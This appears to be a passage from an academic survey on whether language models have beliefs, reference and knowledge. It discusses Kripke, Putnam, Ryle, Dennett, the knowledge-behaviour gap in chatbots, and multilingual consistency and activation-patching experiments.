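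Goldstein and Levinstein also acknowledge evidence against this view. GPT-4o and similar models failed simple variants of a well-known logic puzzle about what other people know, and some models that learned that A is B could not work out that B is A. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in these cases the representations may exist but depend heavily on context. They add that a system can meet their conditions to varying degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of them.

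Beliefs require more than representations, because they must combine with desires to produce action. In Stalnaker's account, which Goldstein and Levinstein quote, believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. For example, a woman who wants her key and believes it is in the drawer will tend to open the drawer.

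Producing text can count as acting, and models sometimes seem to act for reasons. In one study of bargaining games, a version of ChatGPT made more generous offers after it had to respond to offers itself. Goldstein and Levinstein find even stronger hints of this in coding agents, which plan, test and revise software over many steps. But users set these agents' goals, and, as Goldstein and Levinstein describe them, the agents keep no memory between sessions.

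They take instability more seriously than any other difficulty. A slight change in a question can make a model behave quite differently, which makes it hard to attribute stable beliefs and goals to it. One possible answer is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and therefore doesn't always say what it knows or believes. But almost any inconsistency could be explained this way after the fact, so researchers would have to identify the belief inside the model independently of what it says.

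### What the structure is about

Suppose researchers find a state in a model that varies with a town's latitude, and changing the state changes the model's answers about places in the expected way. The problem from the frog example still applies. The state carries information about how far north a town is, but also about the sort of text in which the town's name appears. If many writers wrongly describe a town as further north than it is, and the state matches what they write, then the model has made a mistake if the state is supposed to track places, but not if it is supposed to track text.

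Whether a state represents places or descriptions of places depends on what the state is supposed to do. Finding more structure wouldn't settle the question, since both could match it, and neither would an intervention, since it would change the model's sentences in the same way in either case. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that training on prediction could select states for tracking the world, because this helps a model to predict text. Tracking the world works well for this where the text is accurate, but where writers share a mistake, a base model predicts them better by repeating it. The best predictor might represent both a town's real position and the common error about it, but training on prediction alone would not favour the truth over the error in what the model writes. Later training for accuracy might, and in that case what a state represents depends on the model's history as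 well as its internal structure.

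## The view that meaning comes from the language community

Many philosophers think what a word refers to also depends on its history. A person who knows nothing about France can still use "Lyon" to refer to Lyon, because other people attached the name to the city long ago and passed it on. If a model can acquire words in this way, its words can refer to things it has very little information about.

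### How a word keeps its reference

According to an older theory, usually credited to Frege and Russell, a name refers to whatever fits the information a speaker associates with it. Saul Kripke objected in *Naming and Necessity* that speakers often have too little information for this. Someone who has heard of Richard Feynman may know only that he is a famous physicist, which is equally true of Murray Gell-Mann. But when this person says "Feynman", he refers to Feynman. Kripke's explanation is that Feynman's parents named him, people who knew him used the name with others, and a chain of such conversations eventually reached the speaker, who may not remember where he heard it.

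Kripke thought that words for natural kinds, such as "water", work in much the same way. We can imagine people attaching "water" to some samples of liquid and to anything else of the same kind. They don't have to know what makes something the same kind. People talked about water for thousands of years before chemists discovered that it is H₂O.

Hilary Putnam argued for a similar conclusion in 1975 by imagining a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical composition. It looks and tastes like water, and the people there call it "water". Before anyone knew chemistry, a woman on Earth and her double on the other planet could have had the same thoughts about what they called "water". Putnam held that they were still referring to different liquids, because the liquid around them was different. He also said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech,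 but that his word "elm" still referred to elms because other members of his community could tell the difference.

### Models as borrowers

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied these ideas to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). People today refer to Shakespeare without having met him, so a model's lack of contact with him can't by itself stop its words from referring to him. Lederman and Mahowald summarise the proposal in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* as the view that whether a model's words refer depends on whether it belongs to our speech community.

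A text-only model can't point at a baby and name it, but its training text comes from people whose uses of "Feynman" trace back to Feynman, and perhaps the model can become another link in that chain. If so, Bender and Koller's octopus could refer to coconuts even though it wouldn't recognise one, just as Putnam could refer to elms.

This also suggests an answer to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example of English\*, the language whose text has the same statistics as ours but whose words mean different things. A defender of Putnam can accept that models trained on the two languages would have identical weights, and still hold that the models' words would refer to different things, as the woman's and her double's do. The two sides would then disagree about what it takes to inherit a word's reference.

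### What could replace the borrower's intention

Kripke concluded that to borrow a name, a person must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. In his example, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, so when she calls the animal, the name no longer refers to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model would need such an intention. The philosopher Fintan Mallory thinks that it would, and that a causal link between a chatbot's output and its training text is therefore not enough for the chatbot to borrow a name.

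Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no intentions and asks what the intention was supposed to achieve. People mostly use names automatically, and Koch argues that someone who has learned "Feynman" doesn't need to renew her intention each time she says it. She only has to avoid deciding to use it for something else, and a system without intentions can't make such a decision. When she first learns the name, however, something has to connect her future use of it with other people's use. An intention can make this connection in a person, and Koch says the design makes it in a model, because training makes the model use words the way they are used in the training text.

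This works better for "Feynman" than for "Napoleon". Writers have used "Napoleon" for an emperor, a pastry and the pig in *Animal Farm*, and a model that copies how people use the word copies all of these uses. Something still has to determine which Napoleon a sentence is about. When Sita said that a bat was stuck in the window, her intention seemed to determine which kind of bat she meant. In a model, the surrounding text or the internal state that attention computes from it might determine which meaning applies, but the fact that the model was designed to follow general usage doesn't.

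Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks people have been applying the wrong kind of theory to language models. Theories of how thoughts get their content set conditions that he doubts models meet, but using a word that already has a meaning may require less. He cites Emma Borg's argument that speakers' intentions may explain how a linguistic convention began, even if not everyone who later follows it needs the same intentions.

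Grindrod then adapts a theory by Gareth Evans, who doubted that speakers could preserve a name's reference just by intending to. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, and Marco Polo applied it to the island by mistake while trying to follow local usage. Evans later proposed that each name has a *naming practice*, a body of information that circulates in a community. *Producers* can recognise the named person or thing and add new information from their own dealings with it. *Consumers* only take up information already circulating. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", but we can all still use it to refer to him.

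Grindrod proposes that text-only models are consumers of every name they use. He infers that they have taken up the relevant information because they answer questions flexibly and because, in some studies, early models such as GPT-2 showed some ability to classify names as those of people, places or organisations. His condition is more demanding than Koch's because a model must store information about Aristotle, although some of it can be false. Consumers can sometimes change a practice too. For example, an influential ancient historian could have spread a falsehood about Aristotle, and Grindrod allows that a model with enough influence could do the same.

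Evans required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly because many names have more than one bearer. Grindrod drops this condition, so he has to explain what determines which Napoleon a sentence is about. He mentions the suggestion that later events, such as how the conversation continues, could settle it.

Grindrod takes a second theory from Ruth Millikan, who explains the meaning of a word by why people keep reproducing it. Speakers keep saying "water", and hearers keep responding to it, because both benefit when the word gets hearers to think about water. She calls this effect the word's *stabilizing function*. A new use of "water" has the usual meaning if this function helps explain why someone or something produced it. An ant that happens to trace the word in sand fails this test. He thinks a language model passes, because training has made it sensitive to the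 factors that led people to use the word in the past.

But he says that a program that predicts each word only from the one before it would not pass, because its analysis of how people use words is too shallow. Yet even this program might produce "water" after "drink" because people drink water and talk about it, so the word's function seems to explain a little of what the program does. A large language model may differ from this program only in degree, which makes it hard to draw a line between them.

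### Libraries and new names

The comparison in Lederman and Mahowald's title comes from the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who regards models as a cultural technology like libraries or the printing press. Lederman and Mahowald develop her idea into *bibliotechnism*, the view that models pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopied page of a biography refers to Shakespeare because the biographer did, even if the page was copied by accident. Lederman and Mahowald call this *derivative* meaning. But models constantly write sentences that nobody has written before, and these can't be copies.

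To explain how a new sentence could have derivative meaning, they start with much simpler programs. Suppose a program picks single words at random from a large body of text. When it picks "Shakespeare", the word still refers to him, as it would on a photocopy. But if the program happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because only chance put the words in that order. Suppose another program takes that sentence from its text and replaces the name, giving "Plato was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, even if nobody has ever thought it, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence.

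A language model needs to preserve more than grammar, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that it also needs to preserve *intelligibility*, which means that someone could understand the sentence by following the conventions of English. Models trained on intelligible text nearly always produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. So a new sentence can inherit from the training text both the meanings of its words and whatever makes those words mean something together.

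This doesn't explain how new names refer. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them, and give true facts so that the user could guess who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But the task succeeds only if nobody in the training text called him that, so the name can't have inherited its reference from that text.

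The example is also awkward for Koch, who says that models can't depart from established usage as the aardvark's owner did. A model could presumably call Robespierre "Napoleon" too, if a user asked it to.

Lederman and Mahowald consider several ways people might still give the new name its reference. The people who rated the model's answers during training might do so, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could perform the task well enough for their names to refer too. Perhaps the model's makers give the name its reference, as a thermometer's maker intends its readings to stand for temperatures, including ones nobody has thought about. But one team might build a model as a chatbot while another built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's invented names referred.

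The user's intentions might also give the name "Marion Starlight" its reference. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a program feeding random text into the model could produce the same prompt by chance, and they think the name would still refer to Robespierre. Finally, the reader might give the name its reference. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have proposed that text means whatever would let an interpreter gain the most knowledge from it. Lederman and Mahowald object that if a frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain, this theory would count its croak as an English word.

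The user's intention may be enough to explain why the name refers in Lederman and Mahowald's actual conversation with GPT-4, since a person wrote the prompt and wanted the name to stand for someone. Their objection assumes that the name would still refer if the prompt had arisen by chance, and a defender of the library view could deny this. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with a broader version of this answer, which accepts that most of what models write has derivative meaning but denies that the new names models produce mean anything. The drawback is that this answer treats text that seems meaningful as meaningless.

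According to the standard theory, a person introduces a name by intending to refer to something with it. If the new names do refer, this theory offers a simple explanation, so Lederman and Mahowald take the names as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They count a system as having these states if attributing them explains its behaviour well, whether or not it is conscious.

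Another reason to look inside the model is that much of what GPT-4 wrote about Marion Starlight also fits Louis de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and died on the same day. If the name refers to Robespierre and not to Saint-Just, something other than the description seems to determine that. With a model whose internal activity is accessible, researchers could check whether the activity for an invented name resembles the activity for "Robespierre", and whether changing it to resemble the activity for "Saint-Just" changes what the model writes next. If both were true, the model would have something close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an implicit intention, which the language community couldn't have supplied.

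### Training on human judgements

Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a model's internal states, and not only its words, can be about the world. A model is connected to the world through other people, but most people are connected to enriched uranium in the same way. To be about the world, internal states also need a function, which training on human preferences can supply.

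They illustrate this with a simplified case in which only accuracy matters. People choose the more accurate of a model's answers to the same question, and training makes the preferred answers more probable. Suppose one question is whether Lyon is north of Marseille. A state that tracks how far north cities are would help the model give the preferred answer, so training would tend to strengthen it. Tracking latitude would then be the state's function, as detecting flies was in the frog example. The state would have this function even if the model made many mistakes, because a state's function doesn't depend on how often the state performs it successfully.

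Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that learning to predict text can sometimes have the same effect, at least in limited domains such as board games, where strict rules determine which moves can appear in the text. Grindrod doubts this, because a model could also become very good at predicting an artificial language whose words stood for nothing. Success at prediction alone therefore doesn't seem to connect a model's states to the world.

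Grindrod also objects to the argument from human preferences. Models were already impressive before this relatively minor stage of training, so it would be odd if it determined whether their states are about anything. Mollo and Millière answer that whether a system is impressive is a separate question from whether its states are about the world, since simple animals have such states without doing anything very impressive. This seems right, but shared mistakes are a problem here, as they are in learning from text. Raters choose the answers they *believe* are true, so the state's function might only be to track their beliefs about latitude. Mollo and Millière's argument is strongest where raters check answers against something else, such as a map or a measurement.

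### An identical copy with no history

If history matters this much, two models with exactly the same weights could differ in what their states are about. Mollo and Millière imagine a new model whose randomly set weights happen to match those of a fully trained chatbot exactly. They accept that the new model's internal states would not be about anything, because it has never learned anything and nothing has given those states a function. Even a little training would begin to change this. In a variation, the new model learns only to predict text but happens to end up with the chatbot's weights. Its states would then have only the functions that learning to predict text can provide.

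Many people find this hard to accept. The chatbot and its accidental copy would answer every question in the same way, so any difference in what their states are about would not affect what they write. Someone could therefore explain their answers by studying only what is inside them and ignoring their histories. Those who think internal structure helps fix reference, as Søgaard does, could say that the copy keeps whatever the structure contributes to reference.

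A defender of the historical view can reply that history explains why the answers are true. When the trained chatbot writes that Lyon is north of Marseille, it is right because its training text or feedback came from people who knew where the cities are, whereas the accidental copy is right by luck. We normally distinguish knowledge from lucky guesses, so history may matter to whether a model knows something even if it doesn't affect how the model behaves.

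### Reference without knowledge

A word can refer to something even if the speaker has no correct information about it. Koch imagines a woman called Martha who has never heard of Barack Obama until a conspiracy theorist tells her that he wasn't born in the United States. Everything she has heard about him is false, but when she repeats it or asks who he is, she is talking about Obama. On Lederman and Mahowald's account, even when the program that picks words at random produces "Shakespeare", the word refers to Shakespeare, though the program has no information about him.

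If this view is right, a model's expressions can have meaning even when the model lacks the matching knowledge. Its word "Feynman" can refer to Feynman even if the model knows little about him, so showing that the word refers isn't enough to show that the model knows anything. Reference does make it possible for the model to be wrong about him. If it writes that Feynman was a chemist, the sentence is false only because "Feynman" refers to a particular man, who was a physicist.

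## The view that knowing is an ability and not a store

Both sides in the disputes so far have mostly treated knowledge as something a model might contain. Several twentieth-century philosophers thought this was wrong even of human knowledge. They held that knowing where Lyon is means being able to do things such as answer questions about it, correct other people's mistakes and catch the right train. If so, there is no store of knowledge behind the vocabulary, and no relation between the two to look for.

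### Knowing as being able

In the 1940s, Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting a rule and then applying it. A person can consult rules well or badly, since she has to pick the right rule at the right moment. If doing this well required consulting another rule, she could never start. So some knowing how to do things can't consist in knowing that something is true. Ryle imagined a chess player who memorises everything an expert can tell him and recites it perfectly, but still plays stupidly.

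Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point about words. He held that in a large class of cases the meaning of a word is its use in the language. He imagined a very simple language in which a builder calls "Slab!" and his assistant brings one. We would judge whether the assistant understands by what he brings, not by what image the word calls up in his mind.

Michael Dummett turned this into a requirement that any theory of meaning specify what conduct shows that a speaker understands a word. Explaining words with other words has to stop somewhere, as in Harnad's dictionary example, and understanding the remaining words must consist in being able to use them. Dummett held that if two people would use a word identically in all circumstances, there could be no hidden difference in what they meant by it.

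Daniel Dennett applied the idea to beliefs. In his terms, we take the *intentional stance* when we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett held that if this works reliably across many situations, the thing really has those beliefs. In his example, a programmer said that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description was true and useful, although nothing written in the program corresponded to it.

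The ability view can easily describe S.A., who kept the ability to judge drawings of events but lost the ability to match them with sentences. Semantic dementia is harder to fit with this view, because patients fail on the same items whether the items are presented as words, sounds or pictures, which suggests that these abilities depend on one thing. A defender of the view can accept that a brain state makes the abilities possible, as muscles make cycling possible, but deny that this state is the knowledge.

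### One sentence, two kinds of revision

Quine's argument against a sharp line between meanings and facts, which Arai and Tsugawa used to defend inferential roles, also applies to knowledge. Zoologists once accepted the sentence "Mammals don't lay eggs". In the nineteenth century, they confirmed that the platypus, which has fur and feeds its young on milk, lays eggs. They still called it a mammal and gave up the sentence. Perhaps "mammal" had always meant an animal that suckles its young, and they discovered a fact about mammals. Or perhaps giving birth to live young had been part of the word's meaning, and they broadened it to include the platypus. Both descriptions fit everything the zoologists said and did, and Quine thought that nothing else could make one of them correct.

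His first reason was that attempts to define "true by meaning alone" rely on ideas such as sameness of meaning, which need explaining just as much. His second was that observations never test a sentence on its own. Faced with the eggs, the zoologists could have dropped "Mammals don't lay eggs", "The platypus is a mammal" or the report that the eggs came from a platypus, and kept the other two. So none of the three was safe from revision just because of what it meant.

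Grice and P. F. Strawson replied that people do recognise the difference, even in new cases. If a neighbour says that his three-year-old understands advanced logic, we don't believe him, but if he says that the child is an adult, we don't know what he means. There can be clear cases on each side without a sharp line between them.

Even if Quine is right, his argument counts only against separate stores for word meanings and facts. A single store could hold both, and a model's weights may be such a store.

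### Opposite verdicts on models

In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, Gubelmann (2024) uses Wittgenstein's approach to defend models against Harnad's question of how symbols get connected to things. He thinks the question arises only for people who believe meaning is a mapping from words to things, or that the mind works with an inner code of symbols. Public language needs no such mapping. "This is a dog" means something, unlike "tkr br drkg", because a community has norms for using it correctly. A model can infer these norms from the patterns they leave in text.

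Gubelmann also extends the octopus story. If the octopus tapped a second cable, between two islanders who talked only about fending off bears with sticks, it could give A good advice without ever seeing a stick. Most people would be no help against a bear, but nobody concludes from this that they don't understand English.

Gubelmann's case against an inner code in models is weaker. Philosophers proposed such a code to explain how people combine thoughts systematically, for example in drawing valid inferences, and he finds no solid evidence that models do this. On this argument, models avoid the grounding problem because they are bad at systematic thought, so the defence weakens as they improve. He accepts that new evidence could reopen the question, and he leaves open whether models understand. Inferring a community's norms is also different from being subject to them, since someone could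 work out a club's rules from its minutes without being a member.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, thinks a model lacks roughly this kind of membership. Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says "Burundi". A chatbot gives her the same answer. But Bob knows that Alice is asking and that his reply will affect what she believes, and he could check a map or argue the point. The bare model inside the chatbot only computes which words are likely to come next. Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words is not knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", for example, even though the resulting phrase doesn't state a fact. He allows that a model contains knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but people don't mean it literally when they say that Wikipedia knows something.

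The nursery rhyme shows that knowing which word comes next can differ from knowing a fact, but it doesn't show that a model knows only which word comes next. Shanahan's stronger point is that we use "true" and "know" within a practice of checking, disputing and correcting, and a simple chatbot can't go and see whether a pot is full of water. In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that he was writing about how to use words, not about what models ultimately are. He says "belief" becomes more appropriate as a system gains vision, then tools such as web search, and then a body or an avatar. Many current systems have vision and tools, so by his standard the word fits them better than it fitted the bare models he discussed in 2022.

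In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton argues that whether language models speak depends on one's theory of meaning. Nearly all theories accept that language involves responding to what others say, repairing misunderstandings and correcting errors. If a user asks what Paris is known for, hears about the Louvre and explains that she meant Paris, Texas, a model adjusts its answer, and in this sense it takes part in language. Whether its sentences are also about the world depends on whether one also requires intentions, causal links or functions. Leighton thinks we can explain how people and models coordinate without settling this question.

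Leighton reaches one verdict that is not relative, which is that models are sensitive to norms but not responsible to them. When a user corrects a model by saying that Canberra is Australia's capital, the model will apologise, but it may repeat the mistake in the next conversation. A responsible speaker accepts that she must defend or withdraw her earlier claim. Leighton argues that memory across conversations would not make a model responsible, because it could retrieve a statement without being bound by it. But a person with severe amnesia would also repeat the mistake. Dummett's demand applies here too. If a system reliably found its past claims, noticed conflicts and resolved them, it is unclear what further conduct would show that it took responsibility for them.

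### Five definitions and a platypus

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) applied five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists, how much they agreed with each definition.

| Knowledge is | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
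| True belief with a justification | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| A basic state that can't be analysed further | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Belief reached through intellectual virtue, such as aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that leads to correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

They questioned a small model, Llama-3-8B, about platypuses to see how the definitions differ in practice. It answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The strict form of the first definition requires a belief to be consistent with everything else the model believes, and requires the model to believe everything that follows from it. By this definition, Llama-3 didn't know that platypuses are mammals. By the second definition it did know, because it could explain step by step why platypuses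 count as mammals despite their unusual features. It also knew by the last definition, the closest to the ability view, because "Mammals don't lay eggs" leads to correct predictions about nearly all mammals.

The strict test seems too demanding. Many people who know that the platypus lays eggs would still say that mammals don't lay eggs, because in ordinary English such a sentence allows exceptions. Also, nobody believes all the logical consequences of their beliefs.

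Fierro and colleagues interpret the third definition, when applied to models, as having a fact in a "knowledge bank", which makes it the closest of the five to a store. Its unpopularity is weak evidence against stores, however, because the definition comes from Timothy Williamson, whose claim that knowledge can't be broken down into belief plus other conditions doesn't involve a bank. Asked whether language models know anything now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, compared with 31% and 34% of the computer scientists. In both groups, more people thought that models could know things in theory.

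Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, defend language models against the charge that they are "stochastic parrots", a term Bender and others coined in 2021 for systems that string words together by probability without regard to meaning. They call their approach knowledge-first, although they define knowledge as justified true belief. On one reading they allow, a model believes something if it answers consistently when asked repeatedly. They argue that its beliefs can be justified because training connects them reliably to the facts.

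The objection that a model has never perceived anything doesn't worry them. Following Alexander Bird, they hold that any knowledge someone uses to infer more knowledge is evidence. Kepler inferred from Tycho Brahe's observations that planets move in ellipses, and Newton used Kepler's result as evidence for his law of gravity without needing to make the observations himself. People also remember the melting point of lead long after forgetting how they learned it.

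This is a good reply to anyone who thinks all knowledge must rest directly on the senses. But Gomes and Shyam too quickly conclude that AI systems must have knowledge because people have learned from their results in chess and biology. People also learn from thermometers, which have no knowledge. The argument works only if the model has beliefs of its own, and Gomes and Shyam's evidence for such beliefs is that the model answers consistently, which even a very simple machine could do.

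### A machine with every answer

Blockhead, which looks up its replies in a table, is such a machine. Its table covers every sensible conversation of up to an hour, so it can discuss chess, platypuses or Lyon as well as any person. Block nevertheless thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. If knowing is only the ability to respond correctly, Blockhead knows as much as the people it imitates.

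Nobody could build the table. If each of a conversation's 100 words could be any of 20 sensible choices, it would need $20^{100}$ entries, or about $10^{130}$, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. But Block needed only a logically possible case, because he was criticising a theory of what intelligence is.

Ryle noticed that good and bad performances can look alike. A parrot may squawk "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated the premises. He proposed looking at what else the speaker could do. The parrot would soon fail this test, but Block's machine wouldn't fail until the hour was up. A defender of the ability view can accept that the machine knows things, or say that an ability must extend to cases nobody prepared for. The second answer is more plausible, but it makes knowing depend partly on how a system produces its answers. The defender then has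 to consider internal mechanisms, much as Budding does when she asks whether one mechanism produces all of a model's answers about the Eiffel Tower.

### Reciting the rules and playing the game

Block's machine behaves correctly without any knowledge guiding it. Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, argues that real chatbots have a different fault, which is that they can state what they know but this knowledge never guides how they behave in conversation. A chatbot can give the rules of chess perfectly, including obscure ones, and then make an illegal move, or apologise for a mistake and then repeat it. According to Broersen, it learned to describe the rules from texts about rules and to play from records of games, and nothing connects these two abilities.

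He supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose that every text in a model's training data states the rules of chess wrongly but records only legal games. The model would learn to recite the wrong rules and play by the right ones, and nothing in it would detect the conflict. He concludes that in ordinary models, statements and behaviour agree only because the people who wrote the training text connected them. More training would make the two agree more closely without creating a connection between them.

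The thought experiment shows that training can produce a disconnected system, but not that ordinary training does. When descriptions and games agree, a network might use some of the same machinery for both, since this would help it predict both kinds of text.

Ryle's followers can also reply that Broersen models intelligence as a system that acts by consulting what it knows, which is the picture Ryle rejected. People can follow rules that they can't state, such as those of English grammar. Reciting rules and following them are separate abilities, and a chatbot may be better at one than the other. Broersen answers that when people learn of a conflict between what they say and what they do, they give reasons and change one or the other, while a chatbot apologises only because it was trained to. People often do respond this way, but many who condemn split infinitives continue to use them.

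The claim matters more for agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and act through tools as well as words. If Broersen is right, an agent's correct statement of a rule is poor evidence that it will obey the rule in unfamiliar situations. The gap between stating a rule and obeying it should be widest for social and ethical rules, which he considers the hardest patterns to learn.

Recent work does find gaps between what models can state and what they do. The seven models in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but sometimes then failed to apply them. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that in 3.1% to 9.1% of items in a set of cancer cases, models mentioned the correct next step in their reasoning but didn't choose it. Often they asked for more information when several treatments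 were acceptable, which may reflect caution more than a failure to use what they knew. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) concludes that knowing how and knowing that are systematically separated in artificial agents. It contrasts a craftsman, who knows that she can't explain her skill, with a model, which explains itself fluently whether or not the explanation matches how it works.

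Other results suggest that "never" is too strong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that write a correct algorithm as code but make mistakes when following it themselves. The problem goes away if another program runs the code. What the model stated then determines what the agent does, and different code would have led to a different action. This is the dependence Broersen asks for, although it belongs to the whole agent and not to the network alone.

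Written knowledge also affects what models do by themselves. In *KLEAR* (2026), a set of Korean test questions, adding the relevant knowledge to questions of middle difficulty raised accuracy to between 83.3% and 100% for all but one model. Accuracy was still only 62.7% to 94.3% on questions that required models to apply the same knowledge more. Broersen concedes that behaviour can depend on knowledge in a developer's hidden instructions. The same should hold for an agent's own plan, since the plan is also text that the agent reads before its next step.

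This leaves a narrower claim about knowledge that a model acquired in training and hasn't written down. To test it, researchers could alter whatever produces a model's statement that bishops move diagonally, leave the rules out of the prompt, and see whether the model moves its bishops differently in a game.

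## Does the content stay the same when the words or the language change?

If a model knows that Lyon is north of Marseille, and this knowledge is distinct from the sentence that states it, the model should still be able to use it when someone rewords the question, asks it in French, or starts from Marseille instead of Lyon.

The five views lead to different expectations. If a model has only expressions, its answers should depend on which wordings were common in its training text, and a fact that people write about mostly in Italian should be hard to elicit in Swedish. If meaning consists of relations among expressions, paraphrases should get similar treatment because they support similar inferences, but Italian and Swedish could form two networks with the same shape and few links between them. The view that models hold knowledge in internal representations makes the boldest prediction, that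 one state underlies the answers in every wording and language. The community view predicts very little, since "Lyon" and the Italian "Lione" refer to the same city whatever the model knows about it. On the ability view, a model that can answer in only some forms has part of an ability, and we needn't ask whether it really knows the fact.

A model could also use the same content in several languages but access it only when given particular words. So evidence that two languages share some content doesn't show that the content is independent of wording.

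### Asking the same question in other words

"Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" have no word in common, but Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, counts them as paraphrases because they mean the same thing. Whether two sentences mean the same thing often depends on the context. "We met at the club" means the same as "We met at the nightclub" only if the club isn't a sports club. A researcher who tests a model with questions she has judged equivalent may therefore be testing whether the model shares her judgement.

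In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) ask a model a question, have the model itself paraphrase or translate it, and then ask the new version. *Multisense consistency* is the share of questions for which the two answers match, whether or not they are correct. A model that gives Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in English and "Marrakesch" in German is wrong but consistent.

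They tested a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023, so the numbers are out of date. Because the model chooses its words partly at random, they also asked it the same English questions twice. On questions about Olympic downhill medals, its answers matched 88.9% of the time when the question was repeated exactly, but only 61.5% when it was paraphrased. For example, when asked who won the women's bronze medal in 1988, the model answered Brigitte Oertli to the original question and Karin Dedler to its own paraphrase.

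In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a model's answers in German matched its answers in English only 51.2% of the time. Most of the inconsistency came from the instructions, which were complicated. When the researchers translated only the instructions, consistency was 57.9%, but when they translated only the sentences, it was 88.5%. So the model interpreted the sentences much more consistently across languages than it interpreted the task. Wahle reports that rewording instructions can improve models' results, by an average of 6.3% for summaries.

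Bad translations don't explain the inconsistency. Native speakers found the translated instructions largely correct, and keeping only the best translations of the sentences made no significant difference. When Ohmer and colleagues replaced the model's translations with existing reference translations, consistency fell in six of seven cases.

They point out that wrong answers are more revealing than right ones. A model may give the right answer in English and German because it learned the fact separately from English and German text, but it is less likely to have picked up the same mistake twice. Patients with semantic dementia tended to fail on the same items in every form, but GPT-3.5 did not show this pattern. Its answers matched across forms less often when it was wrong than when it was right, and this drop was larger than the drop when identical questions were repeated.

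However, a wrong answer often means that the model didn't know, so there may have been no content for the paraphrase to preserve. A person guessing at a medallist from 1988 might also be swayed by the wording. Questions about when writers were born and where companies have their headquarters provide better evidence. The model generally did better on these in the language of the country concerned. For example, its accuracy on Dutch writers was almost 4 percentage points higher in Dutch than its average across the five languages. So what it could recall depended on the language, though a gap of 4 points also means that most of what it knew about Dutch writers was available in other languages.

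Even a perfect score would have been weak evidence that the different forms share one content for the model. Ohmer and colleagues say their test gives mainly negative evidence, because a model could master each form separately. Blockhead, for instance, could pass with a table that contained every paraphrase. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether the forms share one content.

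### One concept in several languages

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, copied internal activity in Llama 2 from one translation task to another. The model had to translate the German word for "book" into Italian in the first task, and the French word for "lemon" into Chinese in the second. They copied the activity at the last token of the first prompt, after one of the model's 32 layers, into the same place in the second prompt, and let the model finish.

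If the researchers copied from one of the first dozen layers, the model still wrote the Chinese word for "lemon". If they copied from somewhere around layers 12 to 16, it wrote *limone*, the Italian word for "lemon". If they copied from later layers, it wrote *libro*, the Italian word for "book". The model had apparently determined the output language before the concept, so the researchers could change the language without changing the concept.

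This fits two explanations. The model might represent the concept and the language separately. Or it might represent something like "book-in-German" as a single unit and have a separate route from each language to each other language. To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues took the activity for "book" from prompts in five languages and averaged it. If the activity is the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language, averaging leaves the concept intact:

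$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_{\text{book}} + z_{\text{language } i}\right) = z_{\text{book}} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\text{language } i}$$

The researchers replaced the activity for the French word for "lemon" with the average, and the model wrote the Chinese word for "book". If the units couldn't be separated, the average should have produced a muddle. Instead, the model was even more confident than when they used activity from a single language. Averaging brought the same improvement in several other models. Llama 2 could also write a definition from the averaged activity about as well as from the word itself.

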